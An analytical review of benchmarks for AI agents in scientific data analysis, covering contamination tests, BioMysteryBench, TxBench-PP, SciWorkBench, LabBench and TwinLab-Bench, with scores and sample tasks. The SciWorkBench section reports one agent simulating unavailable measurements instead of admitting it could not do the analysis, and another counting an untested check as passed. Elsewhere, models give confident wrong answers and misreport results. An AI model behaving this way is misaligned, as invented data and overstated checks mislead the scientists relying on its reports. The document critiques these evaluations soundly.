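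Another test of causal discovery had a similar result. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) replaced variable names with those of animals, colours or atoms. It scored the proposed links by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the true links without adding false ones. On a small, well-known network called Asia, the score of one method that relied on a language model fell from 0.94 with the original names to 0.62 with the replacements. On a second network, Insurance, the method scored 0.22 with either set of names. Kitson and Constantinou's model could identify both networks when their variable names were disguised, so a model may recognise a network and still be unable to reproduce its links.

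Tests for memorisation need a comparison group, because a model can often guess a missing detail from context. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) hid proper names in passages from scientific papers and asked models to fill them in. Accuracy was higher for papers in the training data, by about 10% for newer models and by less for older ones. Only that difference is evidence of memory, since the rest of the score comes from names that a reader could infer.

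*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) compares four versions of each data table. The first is the original. The second draws each column's values independently, which keeps the typical values but destroys the real rows. The third swaps values within each column, and the fourth replaces the names and categories with codes. A model that has memorised actual rows should do better on the original than on the second version, while one that has learned only what is typical of each column should do about equally well on both.

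People cannot reliably check by eye whether an anonymised item reveals its source. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* compared models with human researchers at ranking a paper's likely authors, and the researchers did worse despite their expertise. An expert who finds nothing revealing in an item may therefore have missed clues that a model could use.

### Changing the result under the real names

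Evaluators can also keep the names and change the result. If the model then reports the published result instead of the changed one, it is relying on something other than the data. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested this on computer code by giving familiar programs new inputs and counting how often a model predicted the output for the old input. Some predictions matched the old output, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. Disguising the names in the code reduced these matches sharply, often to zero, so the names had been acting as cues for stored answers.

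Zhang and Li combined this method with renaming, using real biological data. In one question, they asked the agent which gene marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a sample of human tendon. The published answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li swapped the measurements for PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, in every cell, so that the data pointed to PAX7. The agent still answered PECAM1 in 11 of 16 runs.

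They then took ten questions that named genes and replaced each gene's name with an arbitrary code, in the data as well as the text. The results for three Claude models combined were:

| Measure | Real names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |

This is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone. Accuracy on the original data hardly changed, so the models could do the analysis without the names. With the names present, they often failed to act on data they could analyse. Two GPT-5.6 models showed the same pattern. The no-data baseline also fell nearly to chance, which shows that the disguise worked on most questions.

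Most of the knowledge that competed with the data was general knowledge of the field, not memory of a particular paper. When Zhang and Li removed the description of the study from the no-data version of their full set of 18 questions, accuracy fell only from 83% to 78%. The models could draw on facts that most biologists in the field know, such as that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells. The exception was one of the ten coded questions, which the models still answered correctly 80% of the time without data. They identified the study from its background and reproduced its finding about genes linked to an eye disease. Leaving that question out did not change the overall pattern.

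Whether a model should follow reversed data is also debatable. A biologist who found that endothelial cells lacked their usual marker and expressed a muscle stem-cell gene instead would suspect a labelling error. When an agent found a rod-cell gene most active in cone cells, it said that the data looked mislabelled and gave the textbook answer. That is defensible, but most runs that kept the original answer mentioned no conflict. Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% compared with 61%).

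To test whether a model remembers a particular paper, an evaluator should change a detail that the model could not predict from general knowledge, such as which of two little-studied genes responded more strongly. A model that still gives the published answer on several such items has probably seen the paper. If the evaluator changes a textbook fact instead, the model may give the published answer because it doubts data that contradict that fact.

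### Comparing old studies with new ones

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, used a dataset published after the training cutoff to check for memorisation, then hid information in stages. They tested nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families on three public chemistry datasets that predate 2018. The models received each molecule's structure as a line of text and had to predict a property, such as its solubility in water.

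Busch and colleagues first asked for predictions without giving any examples, and counted how often a model matched the recorded value to three significant digits. The rate was between 0.16% and 0.33% for the old datasets, and 0.13% for a set of antiviral measurements from 2025, which the models could not have seen. To show that the check could detect memorised values, they also asked for standard atomic weights, and the models matched 95% to 100%. The models had therefore probably not memorised the exact values in the old datasets, although they could still have recalled them approximately.

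The old and new datasets still produced very different scores. The typical correlation between predicted and true values was 0.78 for solubility in water and 0.37 for the antiviral measurements. The gap is more likely to exist because the models had learned more about solubility in general than because of contamination, but an evaluator who compared only those two numbers might have blamed contamination. Studies from before and after a cutoff are comparable only if they match in topic, method and difficulty.

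Next, Busch and colleagues gave the models 1,000 examples and hid information in six levels. They removed the name of the property, inverted and rescaled its values, and finally replaced the characters that encode each molecule's structure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation on solubility fell from 0.96 to 0.92, while the correlation on lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat, fell from 0.72 to 0.35. Busch and colleagues advise test designers to treat such a large drop as a sign of contamination or shallow shortcuts. But they found no verbatim memory of the lipophilicity dataset, so the better explanation is that the model could no longer apply its knowledge of chemistry.

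Hiding information can also help. On a dataset of atomisation energies (the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms), Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.06 to 0.44 under the full disguise. Busch and colleagues suspect that wrong prior associations had been making its predictions worse. The rescaling may also have helped, because the original values were large negative numbers that several models handled badly.

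They also tested how much disguise is needed to prevent recall, by applying the same levels to 45 boiling points that the models had largely memorised from Wikipedia. Hiding the name of the property did not prevent recall, and changing the values prevented it only in the weaker models. Recall fell to chance only when they disguised the molecules too. Removing the title and names from an anonymised item may therefore do little to prevent recall if a strong model can recognise the numbers.

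### ArxivRollBench

ArxivRollBench applies the comparison between old and new material to whole benchmarks. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) generate private questions from recent papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before formal publication. They use the questions for one round of testing, then publish and retire them. A program writes the questions, in which the model must reorder shuffled sentences, fill in missing sentences or choose the passage that comes next. None requires the model to analyse data. Liang updates the leaderboard every six months.

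To estimate how far a public benchmark inflates a model's score, they compare it with a private test in the same field. If the model scores P on the public test and C on the private one, the gap is

2(P − C) / (P + C),

which is the difference divided by the average of the two scores. A model with 60% on the public test and 30% on the private one gets 0.67. The full "rugged score" averages this over all the pairs and adds a similar term for tests that have no partner.

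In the 2024b round, Liang and colleagues report rugged scores from 0.48 to 1.41 for 14 models. The Qwen and Phi families had the highest scores, some above 1. On the sentence-ordering questions, the best result in any field was 60%, by Gemini 2.5 Flash in statistics. The questions are fairly stable. When the program generated the computer science set 32 times from the same papers, one model's scores had a standard deviation of less than a point.

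A high rugged score may not indicate contamination or overfitting, as Liang and colleagues interpret it, because a public exam and a sentence-ordering puzzle differ in more than age. If the puzzle is simply harder, every model's public score will look inflated, as all 14 did. Some of the low private scores also look like formatting failures. Guessing among four orders would score 25%, yet Qwen3-14B scored about 5% while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 30%. Answers were limited to 50 tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 words, and had to match the expected form exactly, so a model that began by explaining its reasoning could run out of space before it answered.

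Some models may also have seen the source papers in training. The 2024b round included models released in 2025, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, so Liang's argument that a model cannot have seen papers published on the day of the test does not cover them. Running the same question-writing program on papers from well before each model's cutoff would give a fairer comparison. The two sets of questions would share a format and a field, so a higher score on the older papers would be harder to explain by anything except familiarity.

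## Interpreting a dataset when the answer is known

Hiding a study's source limits how much a model can rely on recall, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the model's interpretation of the data is right. The study's own conclusion is an unreliable standard, because scientists can analyse noisy data in several defensible ways. Anthropic gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that helps some patients more than others. A 2011 paper reported that a genetic variant predicts who responds. A year later, researchers tested the variant in people at risk of diabetes and found no effect. An analysis that pooled five groups of patients then found a real but smaller effect. An evaluator who used the 2011 conclusion as the answer key could have marked a model down for a more cautious and accurate reading.

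Evaluators can avoid judging whether a model's interpretation sounds plausible by asking about a fact that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the data. For example, if experimenters disabled a particular gene in some cells, the evaluator can give the model the measurements, withhold the gene's name, and check whether the model identifies it.

### BioMysteryBench

Anthropic built the 99 questions of BioMysteryBench on this principle. Specialists in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, each found a real dataset and wrote a question about a property that the experimenters had controlled or that a separate test had established. Most of the datasets are raw or lightly processed DNA and RNA sequences. In one question, the model receives data on gene activity in altered and normal cells and must identify the gene that the experimenters knocked out (disabled). In another,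 it must use the RNA in a patient's sample to identify the infecting virus, which was established by a PCR test that detects viral genetic material directly. Other questions involve identifying which organ some cells came from, or which samples belong to a given person's mother and father.

The model has standard analysis software and can install more and download reference data from public databases. Only the final answer is graded, so the model can use a method that the question's author never considered. In some cases the human experts used an algorithm or a database to identify a feature of the data, while Claude recognised the sequence directly.

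Each author also had to submit a notebook of code and results showing that the evidence for the answer is in the data. Writing the notebook is much easier than solving the problem, because the author knows which gene to look at. The notebook rules out questions whose data contain no evidence for the answer, but it doesn't prove that someone who didn't already know the answer could find it.

Up to five other experts then attempted each question. Anthropic labelled the 76 questions that at least one of them solved "human-solvable". It discarded four of the unsolved questions as faulty and labelled the remaining 23 "human-difficult". These labels make it hard to compare models with people, because the experts as a group scored 100% on the first set and zero on the second by definition. The fair comparison for a model is the average score of an individual expert. A new panel might solve some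 of the 23, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* also suggests.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.9% on the questions that experts had solved and 46.1% on the others. In July, Anthropic removed three questions from the first set and six from the second because of outside feedback, and published new scores:

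| Model | Solved by experts, June | Solved by experts, July | Unsolved by experts, June | Unsolved by experts, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82.6% | – | 29.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.9% | 89.0% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 90.1% | – | 49.4% |

Removing questions cannot explain the whole rise. Even if Opus 4.8 had failed all three deleted questions on every attempt, dropping them would have raised its score only from 80.4% to 83.7%. Anthropic probably changed something else, such as the accepted answers or the test settings, so the June and July figures are not comparable. In the July results, Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 by the equivalent of half a question on the harder set, which now has only 17 questions. The improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is larger, at nearly four of the original 23 questions.

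Outside testing broadly supports these scores. On *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard from the model evaluation company Vals AI, Opus 5 scores 79.3% overall. Anthropic's two July figures for that model combine to about 82%. Some difference is expected, because Vals AI used its own agent software and default settings, and counted refusals as failures. By November 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%. Vals AI ran each model three times, and these two scores differ by four answers out of 270, too few to show which model is better.

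An average score also doesn't show how consistently a model solves the same problem. Anthropic gave each model five attempts per question and had Mythos Preview analyse the results. Of the expert-solved questions that Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly at least once, it got 86% right on four or five attempts. On the harder set, it got 44% right that often and another 44% right only once or twice. The harder-set percentages appear to come from only nine questions, so they are imprecise, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern more strongly. A scientist who runs a model once on a hard problem should therefore trust the answer less than the model's average score on easier problems would suggest.

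Models also usually don't warn the user that they may be wrong. Vals AI had a model judge read the final messages of failed attempts and found that models overwhelmingly gave a confident wrong answer instead of expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's models were somewhat more likely to express uncertainty or give no definite answer.

The scores do not separate analysis from prior knowledge. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 solved some of the harder problems by combining its analysis with facts that a person would have had to gather from several databases. That ability is useful in science, but the model might also have recognised a public dataset. Anthropic's account does not report how the model scored without the data, or any test of whether it could identify the datasets. A model is very unlikely to guess which of some 20,000 human genes an experimenter disabled, but it could more easily guess a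 human organ because there are few to choose from.

### Drug-programme decisions in TxBench-PP

Drug programmes mostly have to decide what their measurements justify, rather than identify something definite such as a disabled gene. *TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026), written for the company LatchBio, contains 100 tasks about such decisions. Each task gives an agent the files from one point in the laboratory or animal testing of a small-molecule drug. The agent might have to work out which proteins a compound binds, or whether the compound is safe enough to advance. A program then checks the answer against fixed criteria, such as a list of names or a number within a set tolerance.

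The correct answers come from the designers' analysis of the data, so they depend more on judgement than those in BioMysteryBench. To limit this, Le and colleagues removed tasks on which plausible analyses led to conflicting answers. They also removed tasks with an obvious way to answer without using the data, and wrote many tasks in which a remembered answer would be wrong. In one task, a model correctly found that the strongest relationship in the data was between a vanadium compound and the gene SLC26A2. It then discarded this result and reported elesclomol and FDX1, a drug and gene that textbooks link to a form of cell death caused by copper.

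This is direct evidence that the model relied on the literature over the data. But the tasks over-represent cases where the literature is misleading, so the overall score may understate how well agents do on ordinary data, which match the textbook more often. Le and colleagues do not report a baseline score without the data.

They also recorded hidden problems that should change the decision if an agent notices them:

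- **Wrong species:** the toxicity data come from an animal that doesn't match the one relevant to the decision.
- **Too little free drug:** the total amount in the blood looks sufficient, but most of it is bound to proteins and cannot act.
- **Hook effect:** the signal in some assays falls again at high concentrations, so a strong response can look weak.
- **Contaminated binding signals:** a protein looks like a target of the drug because of contamination in the experiment.
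- **Survivor bias:** the tissue samples come only from animals that lived long enough to be examined, so the worst toxicity may be missing.

Le and colleagues used these notes to interpret failures after grading and did not show them to the agents. They do not report how often agents missed each problem.

The evaluation covered 11 models in 16 combinations of model and harness, the software through which a model opens files and runs code. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 59.3% of its attempts (95% interval 51% to 68%), followed by GPT-5.5 at 55.3%. Newer models have since replaced both. Opus 4.8 passed 72 of the 100 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 41 all three times. The same Claude models scored about four points higher in one harness than in another.

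Most failed attempts included a reasonable-looking analysis. Le and colleagues read 1,834 of them and found that 71% of the scientific errors they could identify concerned the method or the cutoff. In one task, the data showed that a compound bound eight kinases (a family of enzymes) strongly, with a clear gap between those and the weaker binders, but models listed all 33 kinases with any measurable binding.

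The models were much worse at choosing a set of items than at giving a single answer. Their pass rate averaged 57% on four types of task that usually required one number, a yes-or-no decision or one name, and 24% on four types that required the right subset of many candidates. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because a subset can be wrong in more ways than a single name and an almost correct list may earn nothing.

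In seven tasks, models had to combine several kinds of evidence to decide whether to advance, hold or prioritise a compound, and they passed only 35% of their attempts. The pass rate reached 82% on one decision where the evidence was clean and consistent. Le and colleagues could compare all the models on six decisions, and the models' ranking on these had almost no relation to their overall ranking (a correlation of 0.08). Opus 4.8 came last on the six, with 4 passes in 18 attempts. Six tasks are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated, but they show that a good overall score doesn't guarantee good programme decisions.

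### Questions built from published studies

In *BABE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use one conclusion to reach the next. Biologists wrote three questions about each source, usually a recent paper. A triplet has "strong correlation" if a later answer depends on an earlier one, and "weak correlation" if the questions are independent.

One triplet concerns a method for removing a piece of faulty RNA. A protein complex cuts the RNA in two places, and an enzyme rejoins the ends. The model first chooses the most suitable of three joining enzymes. It then uses a chart of the resulting RNA molecules to rank five sites by how often the complex cut them. Finally, it uses that ranking to predict which two guide molecules would best restore production of a protein. If the model misreads the chart, it will probably get the last question wrong too, even if its reasoning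 from the ranking is sound.

The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 52.3% overall, with 51.8% on strongly correlated questions and 52.9% on weakly correlated ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a wider gap, scoring 49.1% and 55.2%. The paper defines these labels in two ways, first as the dependence between questions and later as how closely a question relates to the source's central idea. The small differences in scores might suggest that models lose little accuracy when one answer depends on another, but only if reviewers used the first definition, because a comparison based on the second does not measure chained reasoning.

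Zhou and colleagues also ran models repeatedly. GPT-5.1 averaged 55.1% over eight attempts, but scored 76.0% when they counted only the best attempt. A scientist without the answer key could not expect to reach 76% in practice, because they would have to work out which attempt was best.

BABE also does little to prevent recall. The RNA item names the protein complex and the human gene in the experiment, which may be enough to identify the paper. The item's first question describes the cut ends in words, so a model that knows which ends each enzyme can join could probably answer it without the figures.

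*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) organises its tasks around decisions in laboratory analysis, such as whether the data are reliable, whether an artefact limits the analysis and what conclusion the evidence supports. The test, published in November, has 98 tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, chosen from 647 candidates. Agents work without internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores their output against a rubric written by experts. GPT-5.6 Sol itself averaged 57.4 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 57.3. The judge did not know which model had produced each answer, but it may still have favoured a style like its own, and even a slight preference could explain its lead of 0.07 points.

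The published example shows how little of a rubric score can depend on the interpretation itself. Its data concern ruthenium oxide catalysts, which help to split water in acid. One form lasted about 64 seconds and another lasted 549 hours. The agent has to choose among five explanations for such differences:

- ruthenium dissolves out of the catalyst;
- the oxidation state of the ruthenium changes;
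- water and protons affect the bulk of the material;
- the layer where the reaction takes place is unstable;
- processes in the bulk and in the reaction layer act together.

The accepted answer is the last one, but choosing it earns only 5 of the 100 points. Checking the files and reproducing calculations earn 50, and most of the rest are for comparing the explanations and documenting the evidence. An agent could choose the wrong explanation and still score above 90. It could also guess the right one, because that option combines two of the others, which makes it a natural choice when the evidence is mixed.

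The instructions include the identifier of the source article, which appeared in 2025. Claude Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, so the model may have learned the article's conclusion even though it could not look it up. *BioStudyBench* (2026) protects better against recall by using biomedical studies published after a model's stated training cutoff, limiting the agent's tools to records from before that date, and including a no-data baseline. Its answer key is still the published finding, and the agent has to find the relevant public data itself, so a wrong answer may come from choosing the wrong dataset rather than from misinterpreting the data.

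Some of the failures in SciWorkBench would be serious in a real laboratory. In one task, an agent found that the raw mass-spectrometry files it needed were unavailable, so it simulated the measurements from other tables instead of reporting that it could not do the analysis. In another, an agent changed the settings of a physics simulation to check that the result was stable and got nearly identical numbers each time. It counted the check as passed without testing whether the settings had any effect.

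### What a single correct answer leaves out

Asking a model which gene the experimenters knocked out tells it that they knocked one out and that the data should reveal which. A scientist with an unfamiliar dataset knows neither of these things. The scientist has to consider that the two groups of samples might differ because someone mixed up the labels or processed the groups on different days, or that there may be no real difference between them. The model can ignore these possibilities and look for the gene that best fits the data.

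Tests that contain only solvable questions cannot measure how often a model finds an effect that isn't there. Evaluators could measure this by adding datasets in which both groups received the same treatment, so that "no difference" is the correct answer. One safety decision in TxBench-PP is similar, because none of the compounds should advance. Models got it right in only 36% of attempts, and otherwise advanced a compound because of its activity or a misleading safety ratio. The catalyst task in SciWorkBench, by contrast, lets an agent withhold a conclusion only if the data are damaged or incomplete, so an agent that finds the evidence insufficient to separate the explanations still has to choose one.

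The need for a definite answer also restricts what evaluators can ask. Some BioMysteryBench questions are ones that scientists really need answered, such as identifying an infection or working out which samples come from relatives. But experimenters who knock out a gene already know which gene it was, and they usually want to learn what it does. Scientists still aren't certain of metformin's main target in the body, as Anthropic points out, so nobody could write a reliable answer key for a question about it.

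A model can also answer these questions correctly without considering what remains uncertain or which uncertainty to investigate first. Suppose it correctly names the disabled gene in cells that have stopped dividing. The gene might control cell division directly, or its loss might have stopped division by damaging the cells. The researchers may also not know whether losing the gene has the same effect in other types of cell. Which uncertainty they should investigate first depends on what they plan to do with the result.

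## Choosing the next experiment from laboratory records

Laboratories keep dated records of what they knew and what they did next, so their archives show which uncertainty the scientists chose to investigate first. Gamow Labs, a company that produces data on biological experiments for AI, built the 20 LabBench tasks from such decisions in drug discovery and genomics. An agent sees only the records from before the decision, with no instructions on which ones matter, and must commit to a next step. Reilly and colleagues used the laboratory's decision to write 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria for each task, 406 in all, and biologists checked every task.

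LabBench is easy to confuse with the older *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024), a test of 2,457 questions in eight categories from the research organisation FutureHouse. A successor, LABBench2, followed in 2026. LAB-Bench and its successor are large sets of separate questions about biology research, while each LabBench task consists of a collection of files and a decision to make.

### What the agents got right and wrong

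Five agents attempted each LabBench task once, using their developers' own software:

| Agent | Criteria met (95% interval) | Core decisions (23 criteria) | Experiment design (70 criteria) | Median minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% (34–48) | 52% | 3% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% (33–49) | 43% | 9% | 35 |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% (23–37) | 30% | 0% | 14 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% (23–34) | 26% | 3% | 4.5 |
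| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% (13–24) | 17% | 3% | 13 |

Reilly and colleagues also sorted the criteria by what they required of the agent:

| Requirement | Met, average of five agents | Met by no agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Integrate evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Quantify or read out | 30% | 46% |
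| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Reilly and colleagues conclude from these results that agents interpret earlier experiments well but rarely choose the right next one.

Identifying and choosing were scored on different sets of criteria, so part of the 26-point gap between them may reflect how hard the designers made each set. Most of the gap comes from criteria that no agent met. Without those, the agents met about 69% of the criteria for identifying and 58% of those for choosing, a gap of 11 points. Every agent may fail a criterion because they share a weakness, or because it reflects a preference of one laboratory that no outsider could guess.

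Of the 406 criteria, 182 were not met by any agent, compared with about 59 expected if the agents had failed independently and every criterion had been equally hard. Adding more agents of the same kind would therefore provide little evidence about whether the hardest criteria are fair. Biologists who had not seen the laboratory's decisions could provide better evidence by attempting the same tasks.

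LabBench's results are better evidence that agents seldom specify the experiment a laboratory favoured than that they make poor decisions in general. Experiment design was by far the weakest skill, but GPT-6 Astra met 52% of the criteria for core decisions, more than its overall average. A core decision is not always a choice of experiment, because most of the tasks ask for analysis. Design tasks account for 61 criteria, and each task has 20 to 22, so only three of the 20 tasks are design tasks. There are 70 experiment-design criteria, so some must belong to other tasks, but LabBench still contains few independent choices between experiments.

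### The NF-κB test in second place

Four of the five agents made an error of priority in the NF-κB task, where they had to propose the next two experiments. They noticed that evidence on whether NF-κB drives the deaths was missing and worked out how to test it, but they put that test second, and by the laboratory's standard it should have come first.

The order matters because experiments take weeks and use up material. If a laboratory spends a month describing the NF-κB response in more detail and then finds that blocking NF-κB saves no cells, it has learned little about why the cells die. Testing first whether blocking NF-κB saves cells avoids that risk. A scientist could still justify a different order, such as first checking whether this compound had been given at a higher effective dose. The order would hardly matter if the laboratory had enough staff to run both NF-κB experiments in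 the same week.

Reilly and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-6 Astra after adding the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" to the instructions. Astra then met 15 of the 20 criteria, up from 4. Changing the order of two experiments is a single correction, so the 11-point rise needs explaining. Many of the criteria may depend on which experiment is ranked first, or the hint may have led Astra to describe the NF-κB test more fully. If the first explanation is right, one judgement about priority can decide more than half of a task's score, and the 20 criteria are far from independent.

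### Whether the knowledge is latent

The NF-κB hint was one of five. Reilly and colleagues wanted to check that the hardest criteria were not simply impossible to meet, so they picked five core decisions that every agent had got wrong. For each one they gave Astra an extra sentence that pointed to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. Astra then got all five decisions right:

| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
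|---|---|---|
| Next two experiments on a lethal compound | 20% | 75% |
| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Candidate coding transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| DNA motif evidence across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choice of library preparation | 35% | 40% |

This is good evidence that an agent with those records can reach the laboratory's decision. But it covers only five decisions, and Astra still missed 18% to 60% of the criteria on the hinted tasks.

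Reilly and colleagues go further and conclude that the knowledge is latent, meaning that the models have it but do not reliably recall it. But they chose tasks the agents had just failed and ran each hinted version once. Agents vary from run to run, so Astra might have got some of these decisions right on a second attempt without a hint. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain all five. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of getting each decision right on a rerun, it would get all five right about 0.4% of the time, or about 3% if the chance were one in two. This assumes that Reilly and colleagues reported every decision they tried and did not reword a hint until it worked.

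The content of the hints is a more serious problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes hints that suggest a strategy from hints that carry out the critical step. If a model is stuck on an equation, the hint "try factoring" still leaves it to find the factors, whereas a hint of the second kind would supply them. In the NF-κB task, most agents could already design the decisive experiment but failed to work out what makes an experiment worth running first, and the hint gave them that criterion.

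The hint for the library-preparation task corrected a different kind of mistake. The agents had to choose conditions for Tn5, an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments for sequencing. All five chose the condition whose most common fragment length was 238 base pairs rather than 210, and overlooked a broad shoulder of large, uncut fragments on the chart. Astra's hint was to judge each chart by its whole size distribution. The agents chose badly because they misread the evidence, so the task does not show that they could interpret data but not choose what to do next.

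The hints therefore show that Astra has enough biological knowledge to apply a criterion once someone states it, but they can't show that Astra already had the criterion and failed to use it. The difference matters to a working laboratory because anyone can add a general rule to an agent's instructions if that one rule improves most decisions. If every decision needs its own hint, only someone who already sees the answer can write it.

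Several control runs would help to settle the question:

- **No hint:** run Astra many more times on the same five tasks, to measure how often it succeeds unaided.
- **Encouragement only:** add a sentence of similar length that asks Astra to think carefully about its decision but gives no criterion.
- **One general rule:** ask a scientist who has not seen the laboratory's decisions to write a single rule, and add it to all 20 tasks, including those on which Astra did well.
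- **A poor rule:** tell Astra to rank the cheapest experiment first. If it follows this as readily, the original result may show obedience to instructions more than recovered judgement.

If encouragement alone were enough, the claim of latent knowledge would be well supported, because the extra sentence would give Astra nothing it lacked. If only the task-specific hints worked, they probably supplied judgement that Astra didn't have.

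*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) used a fuller design of this kind, with three types of hint and three runs per task on more than 60 tasks. Agents had to estimate physical quantities from heating experiments, using a simulator that was sometimes wrong. One hint described general scientific practice, another warned that the simulator might be biased, and the third gave a complete strategy of finding conditions where the simulator is accurate and relying on data from those. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 adopted the strategy when given it. The strategy solved the problem when they only had to heat the sample gently, but it did not help when the fault was a glued joint, which required spatial reasoning. So some failures came from not thinking of a method, and others from being unable to carry it out. The five successes with hints on LabBench can't show how many of its other failures had each cause.

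Gamow Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells tasks of this kind, and ended its announcement of the results by offering to produce the tasks at scale. AI developers have more reason to buy them if their models already have the knowledge and lack only practice in using it. This commercial interest makes an independent repetition more valuable, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

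### When the agent sees the results

A LabBench agent never sees the result of the experiment it chooses, so it can't recover from a mediocre first choice as a scientist could. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) lets agents see results and choose again. Each of its 52 tasks starts from the notebooks, raw data and interim conclusions that a real laboratory had at some point in its work. The agent designs its own experiments in ordinary language, and each one uses part of a limited budget. Another AI agent, which has the laboratory's full records, returns the results. It looks up the recorded value if the laboratory ran that experiment, and otherwise uses programs that Wan and Zhu fitted to the laboratory's data. Finally, the tested agent submits a report, and a model judge compares it with what the laboratory later found.

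A report that misses any core item scores zero, so the average depends mostly on how many tasks an agent gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45.0 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 30.7. A sequence of experiments taken from the laboratory's own record averaged 97.8, which shows the tasks can be solved within the budget.

Because the records are public, Wan and Zhu also tested whether Opus 5.5 was recalling them. Without tools or files, it named the source of nine tasks but recalled the conclusion of none. Its average score was almost the same on those nine tasks (43.3) as on the 22 whose source it did not recognise (43.2). Opus 5.5 passed none of 33 tasks when it was allowed no experiments. Wan and Zhu also changed the true state of a laboratory but not the agent's starting files. The agent's conclusion followed the new state in eight of the ten cases that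 allowed a verdict.

To study decisions outside the full task, Wan and Zhu extracted 133 action decisions, about what to do, and 149 discovery decisions, about what to find out. They questioned Opus 5.5 about these decisions in two ways. In a closed-book test, they named the topic of a decision and asked what the model would do, without giving it any files. In a planning test, the model read the starting files and wrote a plan for the whole task. They then compared the answers with what the model achieved when it ran the experiments. For action decisions, the shares of available marks were:

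| How the model had stated the decision | Marks in the run, by closed-book answer | Marks in the run, by written plan |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 82% | 87% |
| Only in principle | 75% | 66% |
| Not at all | 71% | 62% |

Runs with good plans tended to go better, but the model still earned 62% of the marks for action decisions that its plan had not mentioned. It evidently worked out many of these decisions as results came in. A test like LabBench, which grades a decision before any result arrives, may therefore underestimate what an agent would eventually do. For example, an agent that ranks the NF-κB test second might run both experiments and still find the cause.

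Decisions that Opus 5.5 could state in full when asked directly in the closed-book test accounted for only 28% of the marks it lost on action decisions. The other 72% came from decisions it stated only in principle or not at all, even after Wan and Zhu named the topic. The model might have known more than it could show, because some of those decisions may depend on details in the files, which it did not have in this test. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that most failures happen because the model doesn't recall something it knows.

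Wan and Zhu's analysis of whole runs comes closer to the LabBench finding. They examined 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that need experiments, and attributed 12 of the failures to a decision about experiments and four to reading the results or writing the report. In seven of the 12, the model accepted a mechanism without running a test that could have ruled it out. With only 16 failures, the true share due to decisions could be between about 50% and 90%. A larger budget would probably not have prevented many of the failures. When Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for the eight failed runs that had spent nearly all of it, only two passed.

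The pattern reversed on action decisions that the model had already planned correctly. Opus 5.5 lost marks on 11 of these. It did not run the planned experiment in two cases, and in the other nine it ran the experiment but drew the wrong conclusion from the results or misreported them. For example, it regrew a patient's cell line twice, got low growth both times, and still called the line normal.

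One failure appears in both analyses and shows how hard it is to separate interpreting results from choosing experiments. An assay of a stored sugar in oysters gave results about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount. In the analysis of whole runs, this is the main example of accepting a mechanism without a test. In the analysis of planned decisions, it counts as a planned experiment followed by a wrong conclusion. Both descriptions are fair, because the model read too much into the water check and therefore did not run the experiment that would have corrected its conclusion.

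Another way to separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at interpreting results is to keep the evidence fixed and change the method that interprets it. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) did this with simulated greenhouses, where an agent had one year to find a good way to grow a crop. Three low-cost language models did clearly worse than a standard optimisation method. When Feng applied other methods to the evidence a campaign had collected, their recommendations were not significantly better. This suggests that the evidence was poor because of where the models started and which experiments they tried. The models also planted in two synchronised batches, so nothing they measured during the season could change what they planted.

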